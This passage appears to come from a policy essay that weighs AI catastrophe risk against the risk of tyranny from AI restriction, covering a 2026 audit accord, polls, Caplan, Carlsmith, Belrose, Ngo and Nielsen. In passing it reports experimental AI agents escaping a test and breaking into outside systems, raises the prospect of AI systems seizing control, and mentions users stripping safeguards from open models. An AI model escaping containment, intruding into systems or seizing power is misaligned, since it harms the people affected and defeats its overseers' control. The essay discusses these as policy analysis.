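The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said they also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).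 Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor in December and have no completed audit a year later without breaking its promise.

Even so, outside audits were among the duties in SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. Supporters of effective altruism had failed to get these audits into Californian law, but an administration that presented the movement as un-American asked companies to accept them, without legal penalties. The series of AI security failures over the summer probably did more to prompt this request than the movement's arguments did.

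#### Public opinion

The campaign did not reassure the public. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of respondents held that view, and Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters polled by Reuters/Ipsos said Trump's administration and Congress were not taking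 the risks seriously enough.

These polls asked different questions, so they cannot together establish a trend. YouGov does report rising concern, but news of escaped AI agents or warnings from the companies' leaders, both of which coincided with the attacks, could have caused the rise. The attacks may also have slowed that rise, particularly among Republicans. Concern did not translate directly into political pressure either. Hashim and colleagues cite polling in which 60 per cent of voters wanted slower development even if China got ahead, yet voters ranked AI only 22nd among the issues that mattered most to them.

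### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Role of utilitarian or EA reasoning | Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | Shaped the founder's career and attitude to risk, and perhaps to rules | Ordinary fraud in a loosely regulated industry | A prison sentence, lost grants and a damaged reputation |
| OpenAI board | Two directors had ties to the movement, but their stated reasons concerned honesty | Distrust of Altman among colleagues | Altman returned and three directors lost their seats |
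| SB 1047 | Advocates worried about extinction helped to sponsor it | Ordinary demand for product safety | A veto, then a law on transparency and reporting |
| 2026 campaign | Officials named the movement as an opponent | The race with China, share prices, an election and a contract dispute | A voluntary accord with audits |

Utilitarian reasoning is easiest to document in Bankman-Fried's case, which had the least to do with AI policy. In the two disputes over regulation, advocates won published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a promise of audits. They did not get a world authority or a global cap on compute, and neither SB 1047 nor the accord would have created either.

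A more powerful movement might seek more than transparency. Some advocates think that reporting rules are enough, while others regard them as a small step towards a worldwide ban. Both groups would have supported SB 53 in 2025, because nothing stronger could get past the governor, so support for the law does not show which advocates would stop there. The draft treaties are better evidence of what the stricter group wants, but they do not show how many people belong to it.

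The FTX and OpenAI board cases are better evidence about power, because the people involved could act without first persuading voters or legislators. Both cases went badly, which is a reason to worry about giving concentrated authority to people confident in their own judgement. But they involve one man and four directors, and only two of the directors had known ties to the movement. Bankman-Fried was running a business and the board was dealing with an executive it did not trust, and neither was trying to govern the world's computing power.

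The episodes are also famous because each involved a scandal or a fight. A fair sample would include the many grants, consultations and minor amendments that went unnoticed outside the field, and those might make the movement look more moderate or more influential. Even a fair sample would come from years in which companies, governors and presidents could overrule the advocates. The advocates have so far never controlled a government or a powerful regulator, so no case shows how they would behave without such opposition.

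## Comparing the dangers of restriction with those of the alternatives

Nobody has yet run a worldwide limit on AI, so anyone who thinks such a limit would be more dangerous than AI itself is comparing two things that have never happened. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raises the chance of a permanent tyranny by *b*. It is worth having if

*a* × (loss from catastrophe) > *b* × (loss from tyranny) + (value of the benefits it delays)

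The table uses invented numbers. A good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the delayed benefits are worth 0.5 in every row.

| Assumption | *a* (points) | *b* (points) | Loss from tyranny | Gain from restriction | Cost of restriction | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Tyranny is more likely | 5 | 6 | 100 | 5 | 6.5 | No |
| Tyranny is ten times worse | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 10.5 | No |
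| Restriction adds little safety | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Restriction adds little safety but makes tyranny less likely | 1 | −1 | 100 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |

A loss of 1,000 represents a tyranny so cruel that extinction would be far better. Under a dull dictatorship in which most people still enjoyed their lives, the loss might be only 30 or 40, which would make the restriction in the starting case look even better.

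Counting future generations multiplies the losses from extinction and from an endless tyranny by similar amounts, so it does not help decide which danger is worse. Only the harm from a few years' delay becomes smaller in comparison.

Both *a* and *b* also depend on what would happen without the restriction. The alternative might be a race between companies or states, the free release of powerful models, or a determined effort to build defences, each with its own dangers.

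### Thiel and the fear of Armageddon

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance company Palantir, thinks people worry too little about a world state. In four private lectures in 2025 he put this in religious terms, saying that the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science.

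Thiel's political claim does not depend on his theology. In *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, d'Ancona quotes an interview in which Thiel said that "the default political solution people have" for existential risks is one-world governance. Thiel was talking about all such risks, including climate change, and did not single out fear of AI as the most likely route to a world state.

Thiel also thinks that restriction would do great harm even if it never led to tyranny. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his reasoning that people fight over a fixed pool of resources when there is no growth, and that AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future. If so, a long pause would raise the risk of war as well as delay cures and wealth.

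He accepts that both sides carry danger. In a remark from the lecture tapes, quoted in the magazine Arc, he equates the question of one world or many with the question "antichrist or Armageddon". But he does not estimate the probability of either. His description of his opponents is also partly wrong, since Bostrom opposes halting technology and Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would not set up a world government.

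Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies. Thiel's latest essay, written with Sam Wolfe, describes a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination. Lichtenberg argues more persuasively that casting regulators as unknowing servants of the Antichrist prevents anyone from asking whether a particular rule is well designed. Even so, governments do gain powers in emergencies, and a danger that lasts for decades could justify keeping those powers just as long.

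### Why a world tyranny might never end

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a more careful version of the argument in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Millions starved under Stalin and Mao, yet both ruled securely until they died, so poverty and terror did not bring these regimes down. Hitler fell only because he lost a war.

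The Soviet and Maoist systems softened when new leaders took over. Caplan thinks this happened mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and so lost faith in their own system. A regime can hide this contrast by shutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may become too weak to resist them. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no neighbours.

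Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
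| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

These figures imply that a world state has at most a 20 per cent chance of forming, since 20 per cent of 25 per cent is already the whole 5 per cent. They also give a rough way to estimate *b*. If a treaty on compute made a world state four percentage points more likely, it would add about one point to the risk of lasting tyranny.

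Caplan's worry about world government applies directly to AI policy. He warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the reason for uniting the world, which might be the greater threat. But he admitted that his numbers were guesswork. In a blog post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that anyone frightened by his chapter was taking him too seriously. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, also based on a very simple calculation.

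A limit on compute is narrower than a world government, but it could expand. Inspectors can follow uranium from the mine to the power station without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. But AI chips do general-purpose work for drug companies, film studios and millions of ordinary users, and telling a forbidden training run from a permitted job might require officials to look at what customers are doing. Whoever controlled the chips would control something every industry needed. If governments set up such a system while courts and elections were already weakening, a leader could use it to stay in power.

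### Would a pause make AI safer?

Caplan's argument makes *b* larger. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, in the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, mostly argues that *a* would be small or negative, for three reasons:

- **Safety research would suffer.** Researchers would have to test their ideas on old models. Before 2020, when they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, they produced a great deal of theory that she thinks was useless or misleading.
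- **Progress could become more sudden.** Chips would keep improving during the pause. If performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, as she assumed, it would be 16 times higher after ten years, and companies could train far stronger models as soon as the pause ended.
- **Research would move.** It would go to secret laboratories and to countries with looser rules, which would probably care less about safety.

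*Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate in which her essay appeared, adds that the companies most concerned about safety would also be the most likely to obey a pause, and that China would catch up if America alone paused.

Some of these objections are now dated. Belrose was writing about a pause at the level of GPT-4, which she thought could hardly be better aligned. Anyone pausing in late 2026 would have much stronger models to study. OpenAI's experimental agents have also since escaped from a test and broken into outside systems. The objection about chips applies to the pauses that campaigners proposed in 2023, but much less to the later draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares, which would also ban research on better chips.

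Belrose's remaining objection applies to that stricter treaty. She doubts that governments could ever agree on a worldwide pause, but says that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Since milder restrictions may do too little for safety, supporters who want to answer her need one that is strict enough to help without being too dangerous.

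### Carlsmith's case for a few years of restraint

Carlsmith, writing in 2026 for himself and not for Anthropic, thinks such a restriction may exist. He argues that if slowing AI down is the only way for people to survive some realistic scenarios, then refusing ever to slow down amounts to saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios. He wants governments to be able to slow AI down, whether or not they ever do.

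He also calculates how much safety each year of delay has to buy. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 6 per cent over a century, which Carlsmith rounds up to 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces AI risk by at least:

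- 0.1 percentage points, for someone concerned with humanity's long-term survival
- 0.75 percentage points, for someone concerned only with the lives of people alive today

Carlsmith thinks the first few years of extra research would easily achieve this. But the thresholds leave out the risk of tyranny. Suppose a three-year pause added half a percentage point to the risk of a permanent tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The pause would then have to reduce AI risk by 0.8 points on the long view (3 × 0.1 + 0.5) and by 2.75 points for people alive today (3 × 0.75 + 0.5). Ord put the risk from AI at about 10 per cent over the next hundred years, so the pause would have to remove roughly a twelfth of that risk on the long view and just over a quarter for people alive today.

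Ord estimates that AI poses a greater existential risk than all other sources combined, which is a reason to expect a large *a*. His figures do not settle the comparison, because his table has no separate line for tyranny. He counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours refers readers to his discussion of it. Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about half a per cent per century, but he was estimating the risk for a world without a global regime to control AI.

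How long restraint could last depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for compute. Carlsmith calculates that, at about the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, but automated research could also speed it up. Governments could try to detect secret work on algorithms, but Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would take much scarier than counting chips. He therefore thinks a pause of a few years is feasible but doubts one could last for decades.

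He is more worried about international restraint than about national laws. America's aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes without building or owning any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them. Such oversight is much harder between rival countries. To judge whether a Chinese or American project was safe, inspectors would need to see its most valuable secrets, and each country would expect its own to leak to the other. The countries might end up sharing everything in a single joint project, or one dominant country might decide for everybody, and either outcome would put a great deal of power in one place.

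Carlsmith lists other ways restraint could do harm. Democracies might lose their lead to dictatorships. People would spend longer exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, which existing AI may already be making worse. A badly designed rule might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. For these reasons he rejects the demand that a pause last until someone proves AI safe. After a few years, other risks might be growing faster than the remaining risk from AI was falling.

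### Races and coups

Governments often say that they cannot slow down because their rivals will not. Carlsmith replies that the danger of extinction can give each side a reason to hold back if the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

To complete the example, suppose the country values a future that it leads at 100, a shared future at 70 and a future that its rival leads at 40. If both rush, each has an even chance of getting there first. The expected values for the country are then:

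| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does, so a treaty could work if each side could check that the other was complying. But if the country valued a shared future at less than about 56, it would rush regardless of what its rival did, and so would a government that did not believe in the danger of extinction. Carlsmith accepts that such governments may exist.

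A race can also end in tyranny without any treaty. In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers and officials to follow orders, and coups have failed when too many refused. A leader who could use AI systems instead would need far fewer willing people. The same systems could weaken the obstacles to lasting tyranny that Caplan identified. Software could keep carrying out a regime's orders when human officials might lose faith in it, and a country with an AI-run economy might keep up with freer countries without allowing its people any freedom.

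*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that an elected leader might use the powers of office to seize control. Elections, court cases and new laws take months or years, so they restrain a president only while events move slowly. If AI changed the balance of power within weeks, facing voters in two years would matter much less. The president might also have more reason to seize control, for fear that a rival faction, a foreign country or the AI systems themselves would do so first. The essay adds that the lack of coups in rich democracies in the 1970s is poor evidence about the 2030s. This is a fair point, but it does not show how likely a coup would be.

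While Caplan was writing his chapter, Bostrom raised the international version of this danger, suggesting that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote that, with modern communications, nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. Rapid progress in algorithms supports his view because it helps followers catch up. But if the leader's AI was also speeding up the leader's research, a lead of a few months might be enough.

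These possibilities mean that *b* could be negative. Suppose an unrestricted race has a 4 per cent chance of ending in one group's permanent rule. If a treaty halved that chance but added one percentage point through abuse of its own powers, the total would fall to 3 per cent, and *b* would be −1. Now suppose the treaty exempted governments' own projects, so that it cut the danger from the race only to 3.5 per cent and still added one point. Then *b* would be +0.5. These numbers are invented too, but they show that the sign of *b* can depend on whether a restriction applies to the people who enforce it.

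Carlsmith accepts that slower development could give countries time to adapt their checks and balances, but he worries most about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military supremacy and then imposes restraint on everyone else. Thiel is also ambivalent about American power. Reason reports that he sees the United States as the natural candidate both to become the one-world state and to resist it.

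### Open release and better defences

Jeremy Howard worried that licensing would let a few companies and governments keep the best AI models to themselves. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download would prevent that. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, adds in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) that blocking open models could hold back interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system.

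But, as Meta found with LLaMA, a developer cannot take back a released model, and users can remove its safeguards. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a study in which retraining an open language model to give far more help with dangerous viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen expects safeguards on biological design models to be equally fragile, because the same knowledge makes a model useful for both gene therapy and causing harm.

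Open release would not spread power evenly either, because an organisation with 100,000 chips can run many more copies of a model than someone with a laptop. Open release might even lead to tyranny indirectly. If someone used an open model in an attack that killed a million people, a government would find it much easier to introduce mass surveillance afterwards.

Nielsen would put more effort into protecting people from the results of dangerous knowledge. His model is fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014, through measures such as better materials, alarms and building codes. Nobody tries to make matches that can't burn a house down. Similar measures against engineered diseases might include cleaner indoor air and sensors that detect a pathogen early.

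The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin prioritises such work. He calls his approach "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things, and *acc* for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. These technologies could reduce the chance of catastrophe while leaving *b* at zero or below, and would delay few of AI's benefits.

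This makes defence the most attractive of the alternatives where it works, and people who otherwise disagree could support it. But it may be too slow, because, as Nielsen points out, AI could find new threats very quickly, while a society can protect itself only as fast as its institutions act. He also fears that AI will discover very cheap ways to cause ruin that nobody can defend against. Defences such as air filters would not help against a superintelligence that had taken control of the economy.

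Buterin has suggested a fallback in which manufacturers would build large AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign a permission every week. The bodies could use this to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each permission would apply to every such chip or to none, so officials could not punish one company or spare one army. That would remove much of the temptation to abuse the system. But a shutdown would stop useful work along with dangerous work, and it would not affect chips made without the lock.

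### Who would hold the controls?

The value of *b* also depends on who runs a restriction. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) calls the AI-safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising large sums of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, keeping research secret, and preferring to give jobs and grants to people who worry about AI.

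Ngo acknowledges that all advocates seek some power and that big AI companies seek a great deal of it. But he thinks the safety community seeks power more than most campaigns do, for three reasons. It judges actions largely by their results, and power helps to get results. It believes that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late. It also relies heavily on a small elite with similar motives. He offers no measurements to support the comparison, but the movement's grants, fellowships and former seats on OpenAI's board fit his description.

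Ngo worries that outsiders have good reason to distrust anyone who says they need power for the common good, because selfish people say the same. Outsiders push back, the advocates become more worried and seek more control, and the conflict gets worse. Ngo does not conclude that the community is wrong about AI, but this conflict can reduce *a* by making sensible rules harder to pass. In his later talk, he suggests that centralising power over AI might even make an AI takeover easier, presumably because a rogue system would then need to capture only one institution.

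He recommends informing the public, supporting competent officials even if they are not yet worried about AI, and giving up the idea that it is anyone's job to "ensure" a good outcome. One reader gave the kind of reply critics fear, that the movement could also get better at winning power struggles. The reader admitted that this would be uncooperative but still thought it worth pursuing to some degree.

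Legal safeguards matter more than good intentions, because the people who set up an agency will not always run it. Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight across independent bodies, making powers expire and requiring transparency. His point about aviation suggests a fourth safeguard, and Yudkowsky's demand that armies obey the same limits suggests a fifth.

| Safeguard | How it could lower *b* | What it might cost |
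|---|---|---|
| Several independent bodies share control | One captured body cannot act alone | Slower decisions in an emergency |
| Powers expire unless legislators renew them | Officials cannot keep a temporary power for ever | The restriction may lapse while the danger remains |
| The agency publishes what it does | Courts, journalists and voters can spot abuse | Some reports may help people to evade the rules |
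| The regulator does not own or build AI | It cannot use a superintelligence to stay in power | Rival countries may not trust inspectors with their secrets |
| Governments and armies obey the same limits | No ruler gains a monopoly | Powerful states are less likely to agree |

Most of these safeguards would also reduce *a* somewhat, so a restriction with every possible safeguard is not necessarily the best one. The safeguards would work better in some countries than in others. For example, a court that can overrule a minister is a protection, but a treaty cannot create such a court in a dictatorship.

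Caplan's analysis suggests also asking whether a restriction leaves the world with many independent countries. If governments can leave a treaty, people can still compare their own country with freer ones, and such comparisons helped to undermine the Soviet system. But the ability to leave also makes a pause fragile. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin democratically, but feared that if it later turned totalitarian, no free country would remain outside it.

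### Why nobody can measure the two risks

There is little history to use in estimating *b*. The world has never had a global government, and even the record of totalitarian states is short. Caplan notes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as a single case.

The record of international agencies is reassuring but limited. Suppose ten agencies had inspected dangerous technologies and none had helped to create a tyranny. If each had run a 25 per cent risk of doing so, the chance of all ten avoiding it would have been about 6 per cent. Their record would therefore be fairly good evidence against a risk that high, but it would barely help to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, which is the range that matters here. Existing agencies also have much weaker powers than a body that could shut down AI research.

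Estimating *a* requires knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much of that risk a restriction would remove. Forecasters' estimates of the risk vary enormously, and if the lowest are right, no restriction can remove much risk. Past treaties show only that enforcement matters. As Carlsmith notes, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite having joined a convention against such weapons, because the convention had no effective way to verify compliance.

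Research could reduce some of the uncertainty. Governments could hide test data centres and see how many their inspectors found. Researchers could measure how much an extra year of work improved their ability to detect deception in AI models. Legal scholars could count how often officials had given up emergency powers on time. Such studies would improve the estimates of *a* and *b* but would not show how a superintelligence or a world authority would behave.

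The two estimates are also hard to separate. Someone who thinks AI will soon be powerful enough to overthrow humanity should also expect it to be powerful enough to keep a dictator in office. Someone who expects only modest progress has less reason to fear either, though Caplan's kind of tyranny could arise without advanced AI. Anyone who thinks one danger from powerful AI is likely and the other very unlikely needs a specific reason, such as evidence that the systems will obey nobody or that they will reliably obey their owners.
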